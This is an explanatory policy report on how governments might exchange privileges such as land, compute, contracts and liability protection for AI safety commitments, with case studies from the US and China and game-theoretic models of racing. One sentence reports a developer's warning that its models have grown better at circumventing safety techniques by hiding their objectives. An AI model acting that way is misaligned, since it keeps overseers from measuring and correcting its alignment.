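# Trading Government Privileges for AI Safety Obligations

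## What governments can offer AI developers and what they can ask in return

Governments control many things that AI developers want, and they can attach conditions when they provide them. In January 2025, for example, President Joe Biden ordered the US Departments of Defense and Energy to offer companies federal land for large AI data centres. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) states that a company leasing the land would have to meet government security standards for its AI models and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, on evaluating those models for serious risks.

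Governments have long granted privileges to drug makers, defence contractors and broadcasters in exchange for obligations. It is much less clear whether they can get enforceable safety commitments from AI developers in the same way, or do so without coming to serve the companies they have favoured.

### Basic terms

A privilege is something valuable that a government grants to some firms and can withhold from others, such as a lease on federal land, a defence contract, or protection from certain lawsuits. A safety obligation is a duty to reduce the harm an AI system may do, for example by testing a model before release, admitting outside auditors, reporting incidents, or guarding the model's weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The firms that matter most here are frontier developers, which train models at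 or near the current limit of capability.

Leverage is the power to change a firm's conduct by granting, withholding or withdrawing something it wants. A privilege gives more leverage when the firm has a worse outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses the deal. A developer that can build on private land beside a private power station loses little by turning down a federal site, so it will accept only light conditions for it. Governments have outside options too. A defence ministry that can buy a comparable model from a rival can insist on more than one with a single supplier.

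The main danger is regulatory capture, which Carpenter and Moss, two scholars of regulation, define as firms deliberately and repeatedly or consistently steering public policy away from the public interest and towards their own. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition in full. It is narrower than everyday use of the word, since it excludes a single generous lease, or a bad policy that enriches a company but that the industry did not set out to bring about. Carpenter and Moss wanted a strict definition because most people who allege capture make little effort to show what caused what.

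### What a government can grant

Seven kinds of privilege matter to AI developers. They differ most in whether a rich company could get the same thing elsewhere.

| Privilege | Who controls it | Could a frontier developer find a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Ministries, health services, courts, police | Partly. Web text, licensed archives and machine-generated data cover most needs, but nobody else holds a nation's health or police records |
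| Computing power | Public supercomputing programmes; for chips, export-control agencies as well | Usually, for computing time. Not for chips, if the law restricts their sale |
| Land and power | Land agencies, planning authorities, grid regulators | Yes for land, no for permits |
| Contracts | Defence ministries, health services and other public buyers | Often, from private customers |
| Licences | Regulators, once a legislature has created the licence | Only by moving to another country's market |
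| Market exclusivity, a period in which the law protects a product from competing versions | Legislatures, patent offices, drug regulators | Partly, through secrecy and a head start |
| Legal exemptions | Legislatures, and sometimes agencies | Mostly no. Insurance can replace part of a shield from lawsuits |

Computing power, or "compute", has drawn the most attention as a means of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large AI projects are hard to hide because they often need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can physically keep chips from a user, and they can measure how much computing power a firm has. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control because people can easily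 copy and share them. This matters for enforcement, because a government can cut off a developer's time on a public supercomputer at once, but a model already trained on hospital records will keep working even if the government orders the developer to delete the records.

Most governments own little AI computing power compared with the largest developers, who buy or build their own. Governments have more control over the sale of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using this control to restrict the newest chips to companies that join an oversight scheme for the largest training runs, those above 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

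Land is a mixed case. Leaseholders under Biden's order would have paid market rent and covered the agencies' costs. The privilege was therefore access to ready sites and faster permits, and private landlords can't issue federal permits.

Government contracts give leverage only over companies that want to sell to government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that governments require an audit, to a set level of assurance, before they buy AI services for health or defence. It also acknowledges that some frontier developers do not sell to government, and gives Safe Superintelligence as an example of a company that does not prioritize releasing products.

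American developers do not need a federal licence to release a general-purpose model, so US officials cannot offer one in exchange for safety obligations until Congress creates one. Governments currently grant market exclusivity mainly to drug makers.

Legal exemptions are the privilege with the fewest substitutes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A developer that met their heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (suits for damages) when customers misused its models. Ball also matches the scope of the protection to the scope of the obligations, so if the certifiers took on algorithmic bias as well, the developer would need protection under civil rights law too.

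A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under Ball's scheme, a developer that refuses certification stays exposed to lawsuits. The House draft's freeze on state laws would give the government little leverage over any single firm, because it would cover every developer and officials could not withdraw it from one that cut corners on safety.

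### What it can ask for

Safety obligations vary enormously in what they cost a developer. The following order, from cheap to costly, is a rough judgement, and a firm's circumstances can change it:

1. Publish a safety policy.
2. Disclose test results, known risks and data on how people use the models, and report incidents.
3. Give government testers a model before release (pre-deployment testing).
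4. Let an outside auditor examine the company's practices as well as its models.
5. Protect model weights against theft, and monitor use for signs of crime or attack.
6. Spend researchers' time and computing power on methods for keeping models under control.
7. Delay a release, or cancel it.

Publishing a policy is a small burden partly because many frontier developers already do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how these policies rest on "if-then commitments": if a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, the developer takes a stated step. Developers do use these thresholds. In 2025 several announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. But a developer can rewrite its own policy. Asking it to keep to its published policy, and to change it only with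 consent, would therefore be a much greater demand than asking it to publish one.

The items in the middle of the list take engineering effort and, as Ball notes of most such safeguards, part of a limited compute budget. Delay weakens a developer's market position, and developers bargain hard over it. In May 2026, a draft White House order would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a frontier model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order that President Donald Trump signed in June allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). This bargaining took place even though, as Fortune (2026) reported, the government described the scheme as voluntary.

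Governments seldom ask for safety alone. Biden's order had ten lease terms, and only two of them, the security standards and the testing agreement, were clearly safety obligations. Another, on national-security use, included regular assessments of the models but also required developers to sell the government access to them. The other terms in the Federal Register text covered matters such as construction dates, clean electricity, American-made chips and spare computing power for start-ups. Governments elsewhere ask for jobs, low prices or censorship.

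Some of these demands may be good policy, but it is a mistake to count them as safety measures. A firm will accept only so many conditions for a given privilege, so a government that asks it to buy local chips has less leverage to ask it to test its models. Military demands can even reduce safety if they require the developer to lift restrictions it had put in place to prevent harm.

### How a conditional privilege differs from a law, a tax or a pledge

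A firm can refuse a conditional privilege. If it accepts and breaks the terms, the government can revoke the privilege or at least stop renewing it, so the firm's incentive to comply depends on how much the privilege is worth to it.

A general law binds every firm within its scope, whether or not it wants anything from the state. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a bill under negotiation in September 2026 that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A tax also applies to everyone who engages in the taxed activity, but a firm's only obligation is to pay it. A levy on data centres might slow their construction and would certainly raise money, but it would not require anyone to test a model.

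A voluntary pledge binds a firm only through its reputation and conscience. On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies joined Trump in signing one called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

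*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) explains why earlier pledges by AI laboratories were weak. The laboratories designed the commitments, chose the criteria for judging them, and could revise them without outside approval. Once one laboratory relaxed its standards, the others had a commercial reason to follow. Outside auditors would address part of that criticism, though each company hires its own.

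The distinction between these instruments is less clear when a government controls something that every frontier developer needs. The proposal to ration the newest chips presents access as an incentive to join an oversight scheme. But under it, only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems, so it would in effect be a licensing law. Governments can also force companies to accept contracts, which are then not privileges, even if they pay well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Defense Production Act, which lets the US executive compel private companies to accept contracts that it judges necessary for national defence.

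### The attraction and the worry

Speed is the best argument for these exchanges. Biden's order gave two departments five and a half months from its signing to choose winning bids, and it needed no vote in Congress, while the Senate bill was still a draft twenty months later. Some politicians also prefer deals on principle. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Negotiation also gives each side a reason to share knowledge the other needs. Developers understand their models, and security agencies understand weapons and foreign spies.

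But an official's successor can undo a deal as quickly as the official made it. Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025. The replacement order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers land and also offers loans and grants, but it has no AI safety terms.

The obvious worry is that officials who choose which firms get land or contracts could favour friends, donors or whoever lobbies best. Honest officials can also choose badly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give.

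Dependence may be harder to avoid. A ministry that has built its software around one developer's model cannot easily cancel the contract when the developer breaks a safety term, and it loses leverage as it relies more on the model. Sastry and colleagues raise a related danger, that government control over compute could concentrate power in too few hands.

### Four cases

Most of the evidence on how such exchanges turn out comes from four cases. Since 2017, China's Ministry of Science and Technology has named companies to a "national team" and assigned each a field in which to lead an AI platform. In the United States, the Department of Defense and the developer Anthropic had a dispute over an any-lawful-use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the developer's usage policy. The British and American governments have offered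 developers computing power and land, sometimes with safety conditions. In drug regulation, by far the oldest of the four, regulators grant early approvals and periods of market exclusivity, and require or reward further studies in return.

Each deal can be assessed by what the government gave, what it asked for in return, who checked that the firm complied, and what happened if it did not. Biden's land order specified the first two in detail. It left penalties to security regulations due within a year, and Trump revoked the order after six months.

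## When a privilege can buy safety: bargaining power and the effect on rivals

### Three conditions

A government that offers a developer a privilege in return for a safety obligation needs the developer to sign, to keep its word afterwards, and to believe that a breach would cost it the privilege. Let V be the value of the privilege to the firm, over and above its outside option. Let C be the cost of the obligation, including staff time, computing power and sales lost to delay. Then:

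- The firm accepts the deal if V ≥ C.
- It complies if p × L ≥ C, where p is the chance that the government detects a breach and L is what the firm loses when the government withdraws the privilege.
- The threat of withdrawal works only if W < T, where W is what withdrawal costs the state and T is what it costs the state to tolerate the breach.

Suppose a ministry offers a $200 million contract to a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year, so the contract is worth 2% of its revenue. If the attached safety duties cost 3% of revenue, or $300 million, accepting would leave the developer $100 million worse off, and it would refuse. The ministry's leverage is smaller still, because the developer must spend money to deliver the contract. At a profit margin of 15%, the contract is worth only $30 million to the developer, which would turn down any duties costing more than 0.3% of its revenue.

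This example no longer fits the largest developers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). That maximum was a sixth of the $1.2 billion Anthropic had taken in during the first half of that year. Anthropic then took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The same $200 million is 0.6% of its revenue for those nine months.

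Some obligations, most clearly delaying a model's release, cost a firm more as it grows, while a fixed privilege stays the same size. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If holding back a model for a month had delayed all of that growth by a month, the company would have lost roughly $2 billion in third-quarter sales. The true loss would be smaller, since new models account for only part of the growth, but a tenth of that $2 billion would match the full value of the contract. A contract can be worth more than its price if it reassures other customers or leads to further work, but it would have to be worth far more to make up for a delay.

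The compliance condition is often harder to meet than the acceptance condition, because a firm that expects to cheat without being caught will sign almost any agreement. If losing the privilege would cost the firm $200 million and the government detects nine breaches in ten, the threat of withdrawal can enforce duties costing up to $180 million. If the government detects one in ten, the limit falls to $20 million. The same privilege can therefore secure much more testing than safety research, since officials can easily tell whether a developer handed over a model before release but will struggle to tell whether researchers on a safety team are working on safety or improving the product.

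The loss L can be smaller than the value V, because leverage fades once the firm has received most of the benefit, but it can also be much larger. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing any-lawful-use terms, the company's finance chief told a federal court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work might be at risk. Losses across the whole business could reach "multiple billions of dollars" because other customers might also pull back, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A government that can do this much damage has far more power over a firm than the contract alone would give it, but the arrangement then looks less like an exchange, because the firm can no longer simply walk away. Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that for some firms C includes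 principles or reputation as well as money.

Credibility depends on how much the government needs the firm, since W is highest when there is no other supplier. The Pentagon had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors, which made it easier to leave Anthropic. President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but in September the department was still preparing to move its classified work elsewhere by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

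T matters just as much, and it may be low for safety obligations. An official who overlooks a skipped test keeps a useful supplier now, while the harm from skipping it may never happen, or may happen when someone else is in charge. Firms will expect this leniency. If a firm thinks the government would follow through on only half of the breaches it detects, the left side of the compliance condition halves.

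### What money cannot buy

Cash and contracts give a government little leverage over companies this rich. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. The case for bargaining is stronger when it rests on things that only a government can supply or make easier to get. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, make this case for the United States in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025).

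Their first example is energy. They cite an Anthropic estimate that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. Developers can pay for power stations, and Buchanan and Collins think they should, but developers cannot approve their own environmental assessments or connect themselves to the grid, and those steps can take years. The government also decides which foreign researchers may stay, and about 70% of top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad, according to a Georgetown University study cited in the article. The third example is protection from espionage. A foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights saves its country the cost of training the model. American agencies know things about foreign hacking that no company can find out on its own, and they could share warnings, help firms vet recruits and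 advise on security.

In return, Buchanan and Collins mainly want developers to help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI, by selling the government their models and lending it engineers to make them work. Safety is a smaller part of the bargain. They call for more and better testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), and describe that cooperation as voluntary. They also want companies that work directly with the government on national security to meet strict security standards, which would be a real safety obligation if the standards covered protecting model weights.

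Buchanan discloses in the article that he advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic would gain from the power, visas and security help he proposes, and the 50-gigawatt estimate comes from Anthropic. This does not make the argument wrong. Amazon's chief executive has also called power the "single biggest constraint" on AI progress, and Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, would be worth much less without electricity. But the article is likely to cover firms' needs more thoroughly than their obligations.

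The proposal does well on the acceptance condition because V is large and the firms' outside options are poor, though Buchanan and Collins themselves expect firms that cannot get power at home to build in the Gulf states.

The other two conditions are difficult to meet. Quicker grid connections and more visas for scientists would help every developer, including one that refused all testing. Unless officials can deny these things to a particular firm, it loses nothing by skipping a test. Permits are the most promising, because agencies grant them site by site and could attach terms to each. Protection from espionage is the least promising. If a government stopped warning a careless developer about foreign hackers, a rival state would be more likely to steal the developer's models, so W would probably exceed T. Even refusing a firm electricity would hurt Washington if the firm moved its training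 abroad, which Buchanan and Collins consider dangerous.

Their own historical comparison points towards general rules rather than traded privileges. They would like AI to develop as American railways did in the nineteenth century, when private companies built the lines and government required air brakes, safe couplings and a standard gauge. These requirements applied to railways generally, and no railway earned a privilege by accepting them.

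### How the price of compute affects safety

How much an obligation burdens a developer also depends on its competitors. A developer that spends a month on tests loses little if every rival must do the same, but it may lose a lot if they don't have to. A privilege for one firm can also change how its rivals behave, even though they haven't signed any agreement.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this effect mathematically. In the model, several firms race to develop a powerful AI system. Each buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance (X<sub>P</sub>) and safety (X<sub>S</sub>). Three formulas describe the results.

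| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | P = B × X<sub>P</sub><sup>β</sup> | More compute gives better performance. B is the firm's skill at turning one into the other, and β is how strongly performance responds |
| Safety | S = A × X<sub>S</sub><sup>α</sup> × P<sup>−θ</sup> | More safety compute raises safety. Higher performance lowers it if θ is positive |
| Chance of winning | q = P ÷ (sum of all firms' P) | A firm with three-quarters of the total performance wins three times in four |

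S measures the odds that a firm does not cause a disaster, so S = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of safety. The winner collects a prize only if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, every firm suffers a loss. In the main version, each firm can cause a disaster independently, and in the alternative, only the winner can.

Much depends on θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, capability has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe. That might hold for self-driving cars if nobody will buy one that crashes.

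Jensen and colleagues found that when the firms are identical, raising the price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ > α/β. To see why, multiply both kinds of compute by some number c. Safety compute alone would multiply S by c<sup>α</sup>. But performance grows by c<sup>β</sup>, which multiplies S by c<sup>−θβ</sup>. The net effect is

c<sup>α − θβ</sup>

With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Now double all inputs. If θ = 2, S changes by a factor of 2<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.71. If θ = 0.5, it changes by 2<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.19. Take two firms that each start with an 80% chance of causing no disaster, which gives a 64% chance that neither does. After the doubling, the joint chance falls to about 55% in the first case and rises to about 68% in the second. Dearer compute works in reverse, since firms then buy less of it for both purposes. (Firms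 in the model also change how they divide their compute when the price changes, so the scaling argument explains the result without fully proving it.)

Cheap public compute for all developers could therefore make disaster more or less likely, and nobody has measured θ well enough to say which. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which would suggest that θ is low. But Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline because they have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). That would make θ positive, though we don't know whether it exceeds α/β.

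### Favouring one firm

Governments usually grant privileges to chosen firms. Jensen and colleagues also studied a case like this, in which one firm pays less for compute than its rivals. A large enough discount reduces the chance of disaster towards zero. The favoured firm gets so far ahead that the others practically cannot compete, so it no longer needs to put everything into performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

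A modest discount can lower safety when θ is not too low. The favoured firm is still competing with its rival, so it puts part of the extra compute into performance, which makes its system harder to keep safe. The rival may also cut corners on safety to keep up. As the discount grows, safety first falls and then recovers, so a government with a limited budget could easily stop at the discount where safety is lowest.

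The safe end of that curve requires something close to a monopoly, and dependence on one supplier makes a threat of withdrawal hard to believe. The result also assumes that the prize is the same size however capable the winning system is. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer strictly holds if firms value better performance for its own sake, as seems likely for companies that sell access to their models every day.

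In the model, a government should back the more careful developer when the firms' attitudes to safety differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. For example, if one firm believes that safety is trivially easy, it is better to help its competitor. When the firms' attitudes are closer, helping the slightly more careful one can reduce safety, because the less careful firm responds to its rival's advantage by spending less on safety, and the careful firm may be unable to make up the difference. Helping the less careful firm instead would reduce the pressure on it to race, and the careful firm would keep up most of its safety work even while behind.

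In one set of results, one firm expected a disaster to cost it twice as much as the other firm expected. Halving the compute price for the less worried firm produced more safety than halving it for the more worried firm at every value of θ shown. With a much higher value of A and a lower value of B, halving the price for the more worried firm produced more safety at high θ. In practice, a ministry would have to know these values, and it would be choosing among companies that all describe themselves as careful.

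Which firm to help, if either, also depends on how productive each one is. Suppose one firm's productivity, B, is twice the other's. Of the options Jensen and colleagues compared, halving the price for the more productive firm was best when θ was moderately high. When θ was higher still, helping neither firm was best, though helping the more productive firm was still better than helping the less productive one.

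All of these findings call for caution. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations in general, so they used a computer to find equilibria (situations in which no firm gains by changing its own plan) at a finite number of chosen test points. They describe the findings as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results. Firms in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so it cannot show a subsidy attracting a new competitor or driving out an existing one. All firms choose once, at the same time, and compute is their only input.

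The most important limit is that the discount comes with no conditions. Jensen and colleagues leave for later work a contract that gives a firm cheaper compute in return for a set level of safety, but their formulas show how much safety compute such a contract would need to require. If a firm multiplies its performance compute by c, it must multiply its safety compute by c<sup>θβ/α</sup> to keep S constant. With α and β at 0.5 and θ = 2, a firm that doubles its performance compute must quadruple its safety compute, so a lease that required a fixed share of compute for safety would let risk rise as the firm grew. If θ = 0.5, the firm would need only about 1.4 times as much safety compute, and a fixed share would be more than enough.

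### Paying for safety compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether a laboratory required to spend more compute on safety should take it from serving customers or from research on more capable models. In Gan's model, a regulator decides how a single laboratory divides its compute during an 18-month period of rapid progress. At the start, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

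Taking compute from customers doesn't delay any new capability. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but delays the finished system and its benefits to customers. The better choice depends on how much compute customers could use once the period ends. If their share would rise above 63.5%, customers should give up the compute, because finishing on time is valuable to them. Below that share, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less.

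The threshold depends on the laboratory's starting position. Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research should pay, however much compute customers could use later.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the value of the services they use over the period and the laboratory does the extra safety work early. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Early work helps more because it reduces all the danger that comes afterwards. These figures depend on risk judgments that Gan mostly took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of the actual danger.

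Gan's model gives some idea of what a serious obligation might cost. It has no prices, but if revenue fell in proportion to services, an 11.5% drop would have cost Anthropic about $3.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is 19 times the ceiling on its 2025 Pentagon contract. A government seeking such an expensive obligation would have to offer something like electricity or permits, or pass a law.

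Gan avoids the problem of getting the firm to agree by assuming that the laboratory has no goals of its own, and that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce any division of it. Detection is therefore certain, and the firm's acceptance does not matter. Real auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because some work is both. Gan accounts for rivals only through a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

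### When rivals restrain themselves

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two rival, profit-seeking developers would slow down without government involvement. The answer is a useful baseline for deciding how much a government needs to offer.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between zero and one. If the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster becomes possible, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm can race, or it can pace itself by staying level with safety knowledge.

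Let a be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, b the rate at which profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and h a measure of how dangerous an all-out race would be. The outcome depends on where h lies:

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and two firms that start level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
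- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

These results concern strategies that respond only to the current state of the race. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so at h = 0.9 the firms could either race or pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what. Measured against its starting profits, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up. It therefore races, even though two level firms in this range would both be better off pacing together.

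A privilege would serve a different purpose in each range. Where the danger to profits is low, firms lose money by slowing down, and V would have to cover that loss. In the middle range, a government mostly needs to convince each firm that the other will slow down too. An offer that took effect only if both accepted the same duty might do that with a fairly small privilege. Where the danger is high, the firms already have reason to slow down, so a government would waste its leverage by rewarding them for it.

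Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses, but a disaster that wiped out two companies' future profits could do far more harm to everyone else. A risk in the lowest range for the firms might therefore still be intolerable for the public. The firms would then demand the most in return for not racing in the cases where the government had the strongest reason to stop them.

Public money might do more good if it went directly into safety research. If the danger is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, funding that raised g from 0.5 to 0.75 would halve both cut-offs, to 0.25 and 0.5. A danger of 0.9 would then move from the middle range to the top one. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, so their model cannot be used to estimate what such an increase would cost.

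Their work also casts doubt on the idea that a single dominant firm would be safe. In their model, a leader keeps earning more as its capability grows, and if safety knowledge is far enough behind, the leader races forever. Jensen and colleagues reached their more hopeful result by assuming a prize of fixed size.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers often have stronger models internally than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh added a delay before each firm could see its rival's progress, and found that a longer delay makes cheating more attractive because a firm can build a bigger lead before the other responds. For intermediate levels of danger, there is a maximum delay beyond which pacing breaks down. Requiring developers to report their internal capabilities promptly would shorten that delay. This is also one of the less burdensome obligations a government could seek,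 so even a fairly small privilege might persuade developers to accept it. However, disclosure cannot sustain pacing when the danger to profits is low, and in the version with hidden progress, both firms may still race at any level of danger.

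## Public data and official backing: China's national AI team

In November 2017 China's Ministry of Science and Technology chose four companies to lead the country's development of AI. It assigned self-driving cars to the search company Baidu, city management to Alibaba's cloud-computing arm, medical imaging to Tencent, and speech recognition to iFlytek. Meng and Dai's *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'* reported the selection, and the scheme is still known as the "national team". The selection was an early step in a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, the central government set up an office to carry out the plan with fifteen ministries and departments.

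SenseTime joined in 2018 to work on computer vision. In August 2019 the ministry announced ten more members at a conference in Shanghai, including Huawei for basic software and hardware and Xiaomi for smart homes, as China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019) reported.

Members of China's national AI team received official backing and access to public systems and data, some of which no private seller could have supplied. In return they took on duties, but almost none concerned safety. A different part of the government issued China's binding AI rules, which also apply to companies outside the team.

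### How a company joined

The ministry set out the terms in guidelines on 1 August 2019. They are available in English from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Science and Technology Notice on the Publication of the Guidance* (2019). Each member was to build an "open innovation platform" offering data, software tools and technical services to other companies in its field.

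To qualify, a company had to be a technical leader in its industry and commit its own money, staff and infrastructure for the long term. It applied in a narrow field of its choice, either recommending itself or getting its provincial science department to recommend it. Experts working for the ministry read the application, heard the company present it, and judged the idea, the company's abilities, the practicality of the plan and what outsiders would gain from the platform. The ministry made the final choice and meant to approve only one platform per field.

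Some of the experts were to come from the people running existing platforms, so members could help choose new members. The rule of one platform per field reduced this conflict of interest but did not remove it, because many members competed in one another's fields, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019).

The published procedure can't fully explain who got in. The first five members joined before the guidelines existed. The ministry announced the other ten only four weeks after publishing the guidelines, so it had probably started choosing them before publication.

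### What members gained and what they owed

DigiChina, a project that follows Chinese technology policy, describes what the first five members gained.

| Member | Field | Access the government provided |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | Space to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | City management | City infrastructure, to monitor and upgrade |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
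| iFlytek | Speech recognition | The court system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

Tencent, for example, worked with a Shenzhen hospital centre to screen residents remotely for diabetic eye disease. iFlytek helped Shanghai's courts modernise how they handle cases, and its software helped assess high-school oral exams in ten provinces.

In return, members had to do research in their field, turn the results into products, share data and software, and help small companies and individual developers build on the platform. They also had to pay most of the costs themselves. These duties were probably a light burden, though. DigiChina judged that the companies would likely have built such platforms without the government, as leading AI companies elsewhere were doing. Members also got to shape their industry's technical standards. The benefits to them seem to have well outweighed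 the duties, so the ministry could probably have asked for more.

The guidelines gave members only a general instruction on safety, which was to follow a set of national principles on AI governance and develop "responsible" AI. The only penalty was closure, which the ministry would impose if a platform's operator could no longer do the job or if the platform had a negative effect on society. CSET reads this as a right to close any platform at any time and for any reason, and it is broad enough to cover a dangerous product. But the guidelines required no safety tests or outside audits. Closing a platform would also have hurt the small companies that relied on it, which made the threat harder to carry out.

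Oversight was weak too. Each member wrote an annual report on its own progress and had to set up a system for reporting important matters. Provincial science departments examined the annual reports before they went to the ministry, and were supposed to warn the ministry promptly of any problems. But these departments also had instructions to promote the platforms and give them supportive policies, so their officials had little reason to report that a platform was unsafe.

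The neglect of safety was typical of the period. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the years from 2017 to early 2020 as a time of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation.

### Where China's safety rules come from

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of most of the rules that now bind Chinese AI developers. The law professor Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the main motive was fear of losing control over public debate. In April 2018, for instance, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app, for circulating content that the authorities considered inappropriate. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed the algorithm that recommended videos.

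Since 2017 the CAC has required security assessments for a growing range of online services. A regulation issued at the end of 2021 added algorithm filing, which requires companies to register any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion and submit a report assessing it. Rules on deepfakes repeated these duties in January 2023, and the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services extended them to chatbots and similar products that August. A company whose service could influence public opinion must now pass an assessment and register before launching it.

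Angela Zhang calls this a licensing requirement. It gives the CAC far more leverage than the science ministry had over its team, because a developer that fails the assessment can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. The CAC uses that leverage mainly to control content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a provider has to show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, deals fairly in commercial settings, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A recommended national standard of April 2025 turns these aims into detailed criteria covering 31 kinds of risk.

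The rules focus much less on whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Two state-backed technical bodies issued a framework in 2024, updated in 2025, that discusses both dangers, but it is not binding. James Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems and still leaves catastrophic risk largely uncovered.

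In October 2025 China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, partly out of concern about users' emotional dependence, according to a blog at the University of Cologne.

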